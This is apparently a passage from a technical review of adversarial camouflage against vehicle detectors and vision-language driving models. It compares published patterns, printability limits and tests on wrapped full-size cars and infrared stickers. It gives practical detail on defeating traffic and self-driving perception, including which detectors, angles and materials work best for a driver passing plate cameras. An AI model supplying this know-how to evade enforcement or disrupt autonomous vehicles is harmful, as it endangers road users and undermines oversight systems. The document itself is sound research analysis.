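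### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

A pattern made for one detector may work on others because detectors learn the same task from much the same photographs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* that models with different architectures often extract very similar intermediate features. If so, a pattern that removes those features for one detector should remove them for others.

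A pattern may not transfer to other detectors because it is computed using only the surrogate's gradients and will exploit any quirk of that one model. If such overfitting dominates, better white-box scores should bring little improvement on other detectors. Paint also leaves a car's outline, tyres and windows unchanged, so a detector that relies mostly on shape should resist it. Newer detectors may rely on shape more than older ones. Random paint should also have little effect on a detector of this kind, which can be checked against the published scores.

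### ACTIVE on fifteen models

Suryanto and colleagues published the broadest early test in 2023. They computed the ACTIVE pattern on YOLOv3 and tried it on 12 detectors published between 2015 and 2022 and on three segmentation models. They tested six of the detectors with cars and streets that had not been used to compute the pattern. The table gives AP50 in per cent.

| Detector | Type | Plain car | Random pattern | ACTIVE |
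|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | One-stage | 86.0 | 66.9 | 22.6 |
| YOLOv7 | One-stage | 92.5 | 85.7 | 41.6 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | Two-stage | 83.2 | 69.6 | 30.4 |
| Sparse R-CNN | Two-stage | 82.6 | 70.4 | 42.0 |
| Deformable DETR | Transformer | 83.8 | 47.8 | 14.7 |
| PVT | Transformer | 88.6 | 78.4 | 51.5 |

The pattern clearly transferred, though it was weaker on four of the five unfamiliar detectors than on the surrogate. Belonging to the surrogate's family made little difference, since YOLOv7, which is in that family, resisted the pattern better than Dynamic R-CNN. The two transformers also differed, with one the easiest detector in the table to fool and the other the hardest.

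Random paint explains part of this. Deformable DETR lost 36 points to random paint, about half of what it lost to ACTIVE, so a large part of the apparent transfer did not require a computed pattern. YOLOv7 lost only 7 points to random paint but 51 to ACTIVE. Across the six detectors, those that lost most to random paint broadly also lost most to ACTIVE. This fits the idea that some detectors rely less on surface appearance than others, but even the most resistant ones lost at least 37 points to ACTIVE.

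Universal Physical Camouflage (UPC), an older method that uses flat patches computed on Faster R-CNN, lowered these six scores by only 2 to 10 points despite its claim of universality. ACTIVE lowered them far more. The detectors ranked in a similar order when ACTIVE was tested on a 1:10 scale model, where AP50 was 9% for YOLOv3, 26% for MobileNetV2 and EfficientDet, 40% for YOLOX and 49% for YOLOv7.

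### Better patterns from a single surrogate

Later patterns transfer better to other detectors, in one case without any step aimed at a second detector. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage Through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a different method from GRAC, uses only YOLOv3 and corrects two faults in how the texture changes during training.

The first fault occurs when the car is far away. The car then covers few pixels, so the renderer samples only scattered points on its texture, and the points between them receive no gradient and stay unchanged. To correct this, the program gives each unsampled point the gradient of the nearest sampled point, if one lies within a set radius.

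The second fault is the conflict between camera angles that GRAC also addresses. The program sorts the views in a batch by loss, with the view in which the attack is doing worst first. It then takes each gradient $g_i$ in turn and removes whatever overlaps with the gradients before it:

$$g_i^{\perp}=g_i-\sum_{j<i}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp}\rVert^2}\,g_j^{\perp}$$

The method leaves the gradient from the hardest view unchanged and keeps only the part of each easier view's gradient that is orthogonal to it. It then updates the texture with the average of these gradients.

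The pattern reduced AP50 to 12% on YOLOv3 and 41% on Faster R-CNN without these two steps, and to 2% and 15% with both. Liang and colleagues also retested older patterns on six detectors in CARLA, with YOLOv3 as the white-box target and the other five as black-box targets. The scores are again AP50 in per cent.

| Detector | Plain car | FCA | ACTIVE | RAUCA | Gradient calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
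| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 90.2 | 52.6 | 32.2 | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| YOLOX | 95.3 | 73.4 | 49.5 | 30.8 | 22.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 68.0 | 46.1 | 23.3 | 14.6 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7 | 71.3 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 28.1 |
| DETR | 97.6 | 57.0 | 31.5 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| PVT | 90.4 | 55.0 | 41.1 | 35.4 | 28.3 |

Averaged over the five black-box detectors, AP50 falls from 65% for FCA to 44%, 27% and finally 20% for the later patterns. Patterns that do better on the surrogate also do better on other detectors, so the strong form of the overfitting argument is wrong. But the gap between the surrogate and the other detectors grew from 12 points to 18, and the final 2% on the surrogate greatly understates AP50 on Mask R-CNN and PVT.

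These averages also cover camera angles from ground level to 60 degrees. On YOLOv3, the calibrated pattern reduced AP50 to zero at 15 and 20 degrees, roughly the angle of a camera on a pole, and to 12.5% at ground level. Liang and colleagues don't report results by angle for the black-box detectors.

### Suppressing shared attention

Attention methods such as DAS aim for transfer by moving the regions that most influence the surrogate away from the car. The program finds those regions by tracing the car's score back to an internal layer, which gives a heat map called an attention map. The loss includes the amount of heat on the car.

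A 2023 method known as Boosting also pushes attention towards the background. *PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares both with other losses using one common renderer, although the team reimplemented the rivals and kept only their main losses. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, the average precision of five other detectors averaged 68% for DAS, 60% for FCA, 33% for ACTIVE and 28% for Boosting, compared with 83% for a plain car. (This is the stricter average precision that Lin and colleagues also use.)

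Boosting's lead over ACTIVE comes entirely from Deformable DETR, where Boosting scored 7% and ACTIVE scored 32%. On the other four detectors, both average 34%. This is weak evidence that suppressing attention improves transfer in general.

### Contrastive learning against encoders

PhyCamo itself targets the encoder, the part of a detector that turns a picture into an embedding before any boxes exist. Contrastive learning adjusts embeddings by comparing pairs of pictures, pulling some pairs together and pushing others apart. For each street scene $x$ with an ordinary car, the attacker prepares a reference picture $x_{\text{ref}}$ of the same scene with no car, using an image generator to fill the gap. The aim is to make the embedding of the painted car's picture, $e(x_{\text{adv}})$, resemble the empty street and not the original scene:

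$$L_{\text{emb}}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{sim}(e(x_{\text{adv}}),e(x))}{\tau}\right)-\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{sim}(e(x_{\text{adv}}),e(x_{\text{ref}}))}{\tau}\right)$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to it. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which looks like a misprint because minimising that version would make the painted car more recognisable.) A second loss reduces the overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

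To limit overfitting, the program applies random transformations to each picture before encoding it, then reverses them on the embedding. Features that remain after this are less likely to be specific to one model. It also varies the training pictures by changing their brightness, and by shrinking a scene and having the image generator fill in the border.

Zhang and colleagues computed separate patterns on four surrogates and tested each on six detectors, which shows how much the choice of surrogate matters. Scores are the stricter average precision in per cent, with white-box results in italics.

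| Pattern computed on | RetinaNet | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain car) | 81.6 | 86.3 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 90.0 |
| RetinaNet | *19.5* | 50.7 | 63.1 | 9.1 | 20.0 | 3.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 38.9 | *3.2* | 15.3 | 17.4 | 27.2 | 11.6 |
| YOLOv5 | 21.3 | 7.5 | *2.4* | 20.9 | 15.3 | 4.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.5 | 50.7 | 57.5 | *8.3* | 20.8 | 3.6 |

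How well a pattern transfers depends on which detector it was made on and which it is tested on. A pattern made on YOLOv3 reduced Faster R-CNN to 17%, but one made on Faster R-CNN left YOLOv3 at 51%. Patterns made on RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN worked well on every detector except the two YOLO models, which matters because YOLO detectors are common in roadside systems. The pattern made on YOLOv5 transferred best overall, reducing the other five detectors to an average of 14%. Deformable DETR did badly whichever detector the pattern was made on, as it did with random paint in the ACTIVE test.

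Results for the same pair of detectors can differ widely between papers. In FCA's test, the pattern made for YOLOv3 cut YOLOv5's correct detections by 60 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' test of their own version of FCA, YOLOv5 scored 82% on the painted car and 83% on the plain one. The papers use different measures, but most of the gap must come from differences in the YOLOv5 versions, the pictures or the reimplementation. A single transfer score is therefore weak evidence of how well a pattern will work in any other setting.

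### Optimising against several detectors at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target detector can compute one pattern on several surrogates. The simplest way is to add up their losses, as TACO (2024) does with several YOLO models. When Liu and colleagues gave TACO more varied surrogates, it transferred less well than HTCA, which uses only one surrogate. They attribute this to conflicts between the detectors' gradients. The gradients partly cancel, as those from different camera angles do, and a texture has limited room to satisfy every detector.

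Their own framework, JMOF (2026), first chooses the surrogates. The program shows the same pictures to every candidate detector and records the change each one calls for. For two detectors $a$ and $b$ with gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$, the similarity is

$$S(a,b)=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that both require the same change, and −1 means that they require opposite changes. The program starts with the least similar pair, then repeatedly adds the candidate whose highest similarity to any detector already chosen is lowest. It selected YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet, the last two of which are built on transformers.

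Each surrogate then contributes two losses. A detection loss lowers the confidence of every box that overlaps the car by more than 0.3, whatever the box's class. A feature loss lowers the average activity over the car in the detector's intermediate layers and evens out its peaks, to make the car's area as featureless as possible.

The next step deals with the conflicts. The program divides the texture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, because two detectors may disagree about a door and agree about the roof. For each square it puts the detectors' gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix $G$ and replaces them with

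$$G'=\sqrt{\bar\lambda}\;G\,(G^{\top}G)^{-1/2}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue of $G^{\top}G$. The new gradients are all the same length and at right angles to one another. Suppose one detector's gradient is three times as long as another's and they point 120 degrees apart. Adding them directly gives a step that helps against the first detector and slightly hurts against the second. After the replacement, an equally weighted sum helps against both. JMOF actually gives more weight to the detectors that are still finding the car.

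The program also takes two smaller measures to protect the result. It blanks out random blocks of the texture in each round so that the pattern cannot depend on one small area, and it does not change any part of the texture that is out of view.

In CARLA, the attack success rate was 77% on the four surrogates, 82% on a group of convolutional detectors and 80% on a group of transformer-based ones. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. This standard is generous, because a confidence of 45% would count as a success but still exceed the threshold in Lin and colleagues' system. The groups also differ in difficulty, so the higher success rates outside the surrogates do not mean that the pattern works better on unfamiliar models.

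Removing the feature loss from JMOF lowered success by 13 points on the convolutional group, 15 on the transformer group and 19 on the surrogates. Liu and colleagues take the first two drops as evidence that this loss improves transfer, but given the larger drop on the surrogates, it seems to make the pattern stronger everywhere rather than more transferable in particular. The comparisons between sets of surrogates are better evidence of what improves transfer. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which are closely related, made a much poorer pair than combinations that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Results improved as the number of surrogates rose from two to four, but a fifth, RTMDet, added little because the other four already covered its gradients.

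Patterns made using only Swin-T worked better on convolutional detectors than those made using only YOLOv3, even though YOLOv3 is itself convolutional, because Swin-T's gradients were closer to those of the target detectors. An attacker with one surrogate therefore benefits from choosing one that resembles the likely targets, while an attacker with several benefits from choosing ones that differ from each other.

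In the JMOF tests, every pattern did fairly well from the front, the rear and above, but most older ones did much worse from the side at ground level. This favours a driver passing plate cameras, which view the front or rear, even though the glass and lights there are unpainted.

### Newer detectors and vision-language models

The newest YOLO model in any of these comparisons is YOLOv8, from 2023. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested it with altered photographs. An image generator was trained to repaint the vehicle in each picture in the style of its surroundings, or of something common in such scenes, while lowering a surrogate detector's score. On everyday photographs, the edits reduced the surrogates' AP50 to about 16%. Edits made on Faster R-CNN reduced ViTDet to 40%, YOLOv5 to 30% and YOLOv8 to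 39%, from 88 to 91% before. Edits made on ViTDet gave similar figures. YOLOv8 was affected about as much as the older models, but each picture had its own paint job, and a real car has to use the same one everywhere.

Fang and colleagues asked vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, whether a vehicle was present. Accuracy fell from 88% to about 32% on everyday photographs and from 96% to 11% on aerial ones. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, found much smaller drops when they tested six vision-language models on cars with the RAUCA pattern in CARLA. Accuracy fell by between 5 and 7 points for five of the models and by 0.1 points for NVILA-8B, while YOLOv5 lost about 35 points.

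Differences between the two experiments could explain this. A car repainted to match the trees in a small aerial picture may be hard for any observer to find, whereas RAUCA is a fixed pattern computed on YOLOv3. MohajerAnsari and colleagues had also fine-tuned their models on 7,000 CARLA pictures, and they did not report how the pattern affected the untuned models. But YOLOv5 had the same fine-tuning and still lost much more than the others, so familiarity with the simulator can't fully explain the difference.

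A model that resists a pattern made for YOLOv3 may still be vulnerable to one made for the model itself. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) computes a full-coverage camouflage directly against vision-language driving models, on the grounds that ordinary detector attacks have very little effect on their decisions.

Open-vocabulary detectors draw boxes for any object that a user names in words, not just those on a fixed list. None of these papers tests a car pattern on one. The closest result comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested a segmentation model called SAN, presumably the Side Adapter Network, which accepts free-text labels. A pattern computed on the detectors Swin-T and YOLOv3 lowered SAN's overlap with the true car area only from 84% to 80%, but it lowered the overlap for MaskFormer, a conventional segmentation model, from 85% to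 55%. When the team computed the pattern on Swin-T and a segmentation model instead, SAN's overlap fell to 63%.

Attacks that make a detector report a particular wrong position seem to transfer even less well than attacks that make it miss a car. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) tries to shift the 3D box that a self-driving car draws around another vehicle. It reports that patterns made for one 3D detector moved the final box by at most 13 centimetres on another, though they still had some effect on other types of vehicle.

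### How different the unseen detectors are

"Unseen" in this literature usually means that the attacker did not use the detector to compute the pattern, and rarely that the detector was trained on different pictures. All 12 detectors in the ACTIVE test and all six in the gradient calibration test had been trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled types of object. Both tests therefore vary the architecture but not the training data, which is the situation in which detectors are most likely to share features.

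The segmentation part of the ACTIVE test is one of the few comparisons in which the training data changed. Suryanto and colleagues tested two versions of the same architecture, MaX-DeepLab-L, one trained on COCO and the other on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes filmed from a car. The share of car pixels labelled correctly fell from 90% to 23% for the COCO version and from 91% to 17% for the Cityscapes version, so changing the training pictures gave no protection. Similarly, fine-tuning YOLOv5 on thousands of simulated cars did not stop the RAUCA pattern from working.

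Both results make transfer to a commercial detector more plausible, but neither model was trained on footage like an operator's own. A roadside detector may be trained on years of images from fixed cameras at one height and angle, including many wrapped vans and dirty cars. None of these papers includes the obvious experiment, which is to test a pattern computed on a COCO-trained YOLO against a detector retrained on roadside footage, as Lin and colleagues' was.

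## Whether a pattern still works when printed on a real car

Nearly all the results so far come from rendered or digitally altered images. To use a pattern on the road, someone has to print it on film, stick the film to a car and drive past a camera, and each step changes the image that reaches the detector. Until 2026, researchers had tested full-coverage camouflage almost entirely on toy cars. Two groups have since wrapped full-size cars and published detection rates. In the earlier of these tests, the wrap worked best against YOLOv5, which missed the wrapped car in 17% of daytime photographs and the plain car in 4%.

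### What changes between the file and the road

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show, and an attacker's program tends to choose colours they can't. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, found that patterns computed without restrictions crowd towards the most saturated colours available. Attackers discourage this with a non-printability score. Lou and colleagues' version multiplies a colour's distances to all the printable colours. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, use only the distance to the nearest one:

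$$\text{NPS}(T)=\sum_{p\in T}\ \min_{c\in C}\lVert p-c\rVert$$

Here $p$ is the colour of each pixel in the texture $T$, and $C$ is the set of colours the printer can produce. A vivid green pixel whose nearest printable colour is 12 units away adds 12 to the score.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, point out that researchers usually take $C$ from a generic list of colours and not from the printer they will use. The score is also only a penalty, so the program can keep an unprintable colour if it fools the detector well enough. Shrestha and colleagues instead printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and restricted their pattern, a decal for a vehicle's roof, to the scanned colours. They compared it in simulation with a decal that could use colours spread evenly over the whole screen range. Colour limits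 don't always weaken a pattern, since the printable decal did better on three of six conventional segmentation models, though it did worse on two of four detectors.

A white highlight on glossy film hides the part of the pattern under it, so Di and colleagues chose a matte PVC film.

The pattern also has to fit the car. Di and colleagues started from one made for a different vehicle, so they matched the two cars panel by panel, bonnet to bonnet and door to door. A point $u_s$ on the old texture moves to

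$$u_t=D\,S\,u_s+t$$

where $S$ stretches the panel, $D$ turns or mirrors it and $t$ shifts it. Treating each panel separately leaves breaks where panels meet, which the team smoothed by blending the colours across each seam. The pattern was also the right size only for a 1:24 model, so they enlarged it with a neural network that fills in plausible detail. The detector played no part in choosing that detail, so there is no particular reason for it to help the attack.

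On a real car, windows, wheels, lights and plates have to stay bare. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues measured how much this weakens a pattern in simulated pictures taken from above. Their success rate is the share of detected cars that the pattern hides, minus any cars that it newly reveals. Leaving windows and similar parts bare lowered the rate from 96% to 76%, and from 70% to 44% in a second, more realistic renderer. Building the pattern out of squares about 15 cm wide lowered the rate much less, by 1 point in the first renderer and 6 in the second.

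Coarse squares may do well because a distant camera can't record anything finer. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many pattern pixels fall across one camera pixel:

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

The ratio $\rho = Rg/s$ is the number of pattern pixels that one camera pixel spans in each direction, where $R$ is the number of pattern pixels across the decal, $s$ is the decal's width, and $g$ is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers. For a two-metre decal 256 pixels across, with 5.6 cm of ground per camera pixel, $\rho$ is about 7, so the camera averages about 50 pattern pixels into one. Roadside cameras lose fine detail in the same way. If a 4.5-metre car spans 150 pixels of the frame, each pixel covers 3 cm, and stripes much narrower than that merge into a flat colour.

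In poor light, a camera needs a longer exposure or produces a noisier picture. A car crossing the view at 50 km/h moves 1.4 cm during an exposure of a thousandth of a second and 14 cm during one of a hundredth. Moving 14 cm is enough to blur all but the coarsest parts of a pattern.

### Why most physical tests use toy cars

Wrapping a real car is slow and expensive. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues put the starting price of a vinyl wrap at about $2,000, and a fair comparison of five patterns would need five wraps. Di and colleagues add that nobody can hold the weather and light constant outdoors. A team can instead buy several identical toy cars, give each a different pattern and photograph them under the same light.

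The groups with the best simulation results still test on scale models. Lou and colleagues stuck their R-PGA pattern on a 1:24 Audi Q5, and Liang and colleagues tested gradient calibration on 1:24 Audi E-Trons. Fang and colleagues projected their camouflage onto 18 cm 3D-printed cars, but took too few pictures to report a reliable AP50. Liu and colleagues tested JMOF by covering a 1:18 model in matte film. Their success rates on the model were between 66% and 73%, about ten points lower than in simulation.

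The camera's position alone can make toy cars a poor guide to real ones, so a drop of ten points on toy cars is not necessarily encouraging. In *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), Zhou, Lyu and colleagues took 4,032 pictures of seven 1:12 models in sunlight, shadow and darkness, with the camera 5 or 10 cm from the car. At full size this corresponds to 60 or 120 cm, far closer than a roadside camera, so the pictures show much finer detail than such a camera would record.

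### The wrapped Peugeot

Di and colleagues published what they believe is the first measured test of full-coverage camouflage on a real car, a Peugeot 307 saloon. The pattern came from their group's earlier work and targeted YOLOv3. They parked the car facing north, south, east and west, and photographed it from all around at two distances and from a rooftop about two storeys up. The 394 daytime pictures include both the plain and the wrapped car. The team then ran six COCO-trained detectors on the pictures, with no further training, and counted a car as missed if no correct box scored at least 0.25.

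| Detector | AP50, plain | AP50, wrapped | Miss rate, plain | Miss rate, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.80% | 94.06% | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 98.67% | 95.93% | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | 99.04% | 97.21% | 4.39% | 7.35% |
| SSD | 99.50% | 98.50% | 14.10% | 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.40% | 92.00% | 13.60% | 10.40% |
| RT-DETR | 99.50% | 98.43% | 0.00% | 2.50% |

The effect was largest on YOLOv5 and shrank with each newer YOLO model. RT-DETR, a fast transformer detector, hardly ever missed the wrapped car. SSD, an older one-stage detector, and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car less often than the plain one.

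The smaller rises may not be due to the pattern. The team photographed the wrapped car about a week after the plain one, because the film had to be made and fitted. The light had changed by then, and the team could not put the camera back in exactly the same places. If these differences caused the two falls of one to three points, they could also have caused the rises for YOLO11 and RT-DETR. RT-DETR's 2.5% is only about five pictures, if half the pictures show the wrapped car. The 13-point rise for YOLOv5 is too large to dismiss in this way, and YOLOv8's is probably real too.

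Even YOLOv5 seldom lost the car completely. Its AP50 was 94%, and since AP50 includes low-scoring boxes, YOLOv5 almost certainly drew a correct box in about that share of the pictures. Most of the pictures counted as misses therefore probably had a correct box that scored below 0.25. In others, the detector labelled the car as a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase. In one typical failed attack, the wrap lowered the confidence from 0.90 to 0.74, which makes no difference to a camera network.

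The group had also tested the pattern in simulation and on a scale model. The table gives miss rates.

| Setting | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, plain | 28.8% | 29.2% | 13.1% |
| Simulation, patterned | 59.5% | 63.2% | 63.3% |
| Scale model, plain | 31.6% | 39.7% | 32.8% |
| Scale model, patterned | 19.8% | 47.3% | 62.8% |
| Real car, plain | 3.9% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Real car, patterned | 17.0% | 10.5% | 2.5% |

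The pattern raised RT-DETR's miss rate by 50 percentage points in simulation, 30 on the scale model and 2.5 on the real car. It raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 31 points in simulation, lowered it by 12 on the scale model and raised it by 13 on the real car. Neither the simulation nor the scale-model results predicted the result on the real car.

Part of this difference arises because the Peugeot pictures were much easier for the detectors even without a pattern. The detectors almost never missed the plain Peugeot but missed the plain scale model in about a third of pictures. A pattern that lowers every score by the same amount causes many misses when the scores are already near the detection threshold, and few when they are well above it.

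Di and colleagues blame the weak result on the change of car, the enlargement, the printing, natural light and the robustness of detectors trained on COCO. Their test can't separate these causes. A pattern computed for the Peugeot might do better, and so might one of the stronger patterns published since. They also didn't test the car in a random pattern, so some of YOLOv5's 13 points may be an effect that any bold pattern would have.

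Another 200 pictures show the wrapped car between late afternoon and dusk. YOLOv5 missed it in 7.6% of them, Faster R-CNN in 0.5% and SSD in none. Di and colleagues conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage by hiding its fine detail. But Faster R-CNN and SSD missed the *plain* car in about 14% of the daytime pictures, so the evening pictures must have been easier for some other reason, such as a closer camera. Without evening pictures of the plain car, the effect of the light on the pattern is unknown.

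Di and colleagues also took 26 pictures from a drone. YOLOv5 labelled the car as a snowboard, Faster R-CNN labelled it as a bottle, and two other detectors labelled it as a mobile phone. The pictures show mostly the patterned roof and bonnet, and little of the wheels or grille. They don't report how often the detectors mislabelled the car in these pictures or give results for the plain car, and detectors trained on COCO do poorly from directly overhead anyway.

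### The wrapped Audi

In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) got a much stronger result against a different kind of model. Some self-driving systems combine the pictures from six cameras on one car into a map of the road from above, and place 3D boxes on it. Lyu and colleagues computed a pattern that makes this map look as it would if the target car weren't there. They printed the pattern for a full-size Audi and recorded 150 samples with a six-camera rig. They did the same for the car in normal paint and in CNCA, their older pattern aimed at ordinary detectors.

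The success rate here is the share of samples in which a model that detected the normally painted car fails to detect the wrapped one. The rate was 50% on the model used to compute the pattern, and 47%, 64% and 42% on three others. For the CNCA pattern, it ranged from 29% to 43% on the same four models.

These figures look far better than those for the Peugeot, but they don't measure quite the same thing. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the car's true position by at least half, so the success rate can include cases where the detector found the car but placed the box slightly wrong. A roadside system would still record that car. The pattern was also made for an Audi. The older pattern did more than half as well as the new one, although it wasn't made for these models. Lyu and colleagues didn't test a random pattern, which would have shown how much of that effect any strange wrap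 could achieve.

In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, the pattern's effect also varied with distance and direction. The average precision was 62% for the plain car. For the patterned car, it was 16% at 10 metres, 31% at 15 metres, 33% at 25 metres and 21% at 40 metres. They suggest that as the distance grows, the model loses the fine detail of the pattern and then begins to lose the car itself. From one direction, average precision for the patterned car was 64% at 15 metres, where the pattern had no effect, and almost zero at 40 metres.

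### Weather, moving cameras and random paint

*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) tests six car finishes in nine kinds of weather. It uses a simulator because tests on a real car can't control the weather. The scenes and cars come from CARLA, moved to a newer version of Unreal Engine. The paper applies three published patterns, unchanged, and one of its own to the same Audi E-Tron, with normal paint and random noise as controls. The table gives the AP50 of the DETR detector in per cent.

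| Condition | Normal paint | Random | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, noon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Dusk | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Night | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light rain | 100 | 53 | 43 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium rain | 100 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy rain | 100 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light fog | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium fog | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
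| Heavy fog | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed camera, front | 100 | 96 | 100 | 53 | 20 | 33 |
| Flyover | 89 | 64 | 76 | 82 | 55 | 78 |
| Close orbit | 94 | 70 | 70 | 76 | 59 | 76 |
| Wide orbit | 100 | 95 | 97 | 86 | 49 | 95 |

RAUCA gets a perfect score in all nine weather conditions, but each score reflects little more than whether DETR recognised the car in one picture. The 48 frames all show a parked car from the same fixed camera (raised according to the results table, frontal according to the text), which is why so many scores are exactly 0 or 100.

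The last three rows are closer to a car driving past a camera, because the view changes from frame to frame. No pattern kept the car undetected throughout any of these sequences. RAUCA's score rose from 0 to between 49 and 59. The ALLUDE pattern was computed on DETR from a single raised viewpoint, and its score rose to between 76 and 95. Full knowledge of the detector therefore did not make up for preparing the pattern from only one view.

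Phute and colleagues also ran 100 trials on ten kinds of object, from cars to fire hydrants, and computed a new texture for the conditions of each trial. They counted an attack as successful if AP50 fell below 50%, and left out 14 trials in which the detector missed the object even without a pattern. The attacks succeeded 78% of the time with the fixed raised camera and 20% of the time with the flyover.

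Only the drop below the random-noise texture's score is due to a published pattern's optimisation. At dusk, RAUCA lowers the score by 100 points, but random noise alone lowers it by 90. At night, random noise lowers it as much as RAUCA does. At noon, random noise has no effect, so RAUCA's whole 100-point drop is due to optimisation. Over all nine kinds of weather, the score averages 49 with CAMOU and 42 with random noise, so CAMOU did slightly worse than noise, although a test only at dusk might have made it look like a complete success.

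In the three moving-camera tests, normal paint averages 94, random noise 76, CAMOU and FCA 81, the ALLUDE pattern 83 and RAUCA 54. Only RAUCA scored lower than random noise. Phute and colleagues tested one random texture on one detector, and another texture might do better or worse. That detector, DETR, may also be unusually easy to disrupt with strange paint, as the related Deformable DETR was in the ACTIVE test. Still, a trial of a wrapped car needs a control car in an equally conspicuous but unoptimised pattern, which the tests on the Peugeot and the Audi lacked.

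### Infrared stickers on two Mercedes

The best result on a full-size car comes from a test that included randomly shaped stickers as a control, but it used a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested thin aluminium stickers on two Mercedes-Benz A200L cars, using 3,688 pictures taken from 30 videos recorded in open and underground car parks. Faster R-CNN, which the team had trained further on thermal street scenes, missed the cars in 91.49% of pictures with optimised stickers and 0.66% with no stickers. With randomly shaped stickers it missed them in only 6.21%, so almost the whole effect was due to optimisation.

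Aluminium works because a thermal camera measures the heat radiation that leaves a surface. Part of that radiation comes from the surface itself and part is a reflection of its surroundings:

$$W=\varepsilon\sigma T^4+(1-\varepsilon)\sigma T_{\text{env}}^4$$

$T$ is the temperature of the surface, $T_{\text{env}}$ is the temperature of the surroundings, $\sigma$ is a physical constant and $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, or how readily the surface gives off heat. Zhu and colleagues give an emissivity of about 0.8 for a car body and 0.1 for aluminium. According to the formula, a bare panel at 40°C in surroundings at 25°C looks like a perfect emitter at about 37°C, while aluminium foil on the panel, at the same temperature, looks like one at about 27°C. The foil therefore shows up as a cool patch.

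Stickers designed to fool an infrared detector avoid most of the losses that affect a printed wrap. The attacker doesn't need to reproduce any colours and chooses only the outline and position of a few large shapes, which remain clear at a distance. Zhu and colleagues used five stickers, on the doors, roof, bonnet and rear. After the engines had been off for an hour, the cars were cooler and the stickers stood out less, but the detector still missed the cars in 88% of pictures.

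Some of the stickers' advantage comes from how they were tested. The team tested them on real cars with the same detector used to compute them, whereas the Peugeot, whose pattern targeted YOLOv3, was tested only with other detectors. The team also set the confidence threshold at 0.6, so a car detected with a score of 0.5 counted as hidden. The stickers hid the car from six other detectors in 73% to 96% of pictures, but those tests were only in simulation.

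Zhu and colleagues also tested a 1:24 scale model, warmed with hot water to imitate a running engine. The detector missed it in 85% of pictures with computed stickers, 35% with random ones and 19% with none. The gain over random stickers was 49 points on the scale model and 85 on the real cars. The attack looked weaker on this scale model than on real cars, while Di and colleagues' attack on RT-DETR looked far stronger on theirs. The direction of the error is hard to predict, so researchers can't correct a scale-model result by subtracting a fixed amount.

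None of this helps a driver against an ordinary traffic camera. Colour cameras record reflected light, as do plate cameras that light the road with infrared lamps at night, so the cool patches that fooled the thermal detector don't appear in their images.

### Attacks on cameras overhead

Seen from a drone or aircraft, a car's roof and bonnet are nearly flat, always face the camera and make up most of the visible car, while the wheels are out of sight. A pattern therefore covers the car best from this view, but the car may appear very small. In the aerial pictures that Yeghiazaryan and colleagues use, each pixel covers 12.5 cm, so a 4.5-metre car is 36 pixels long.

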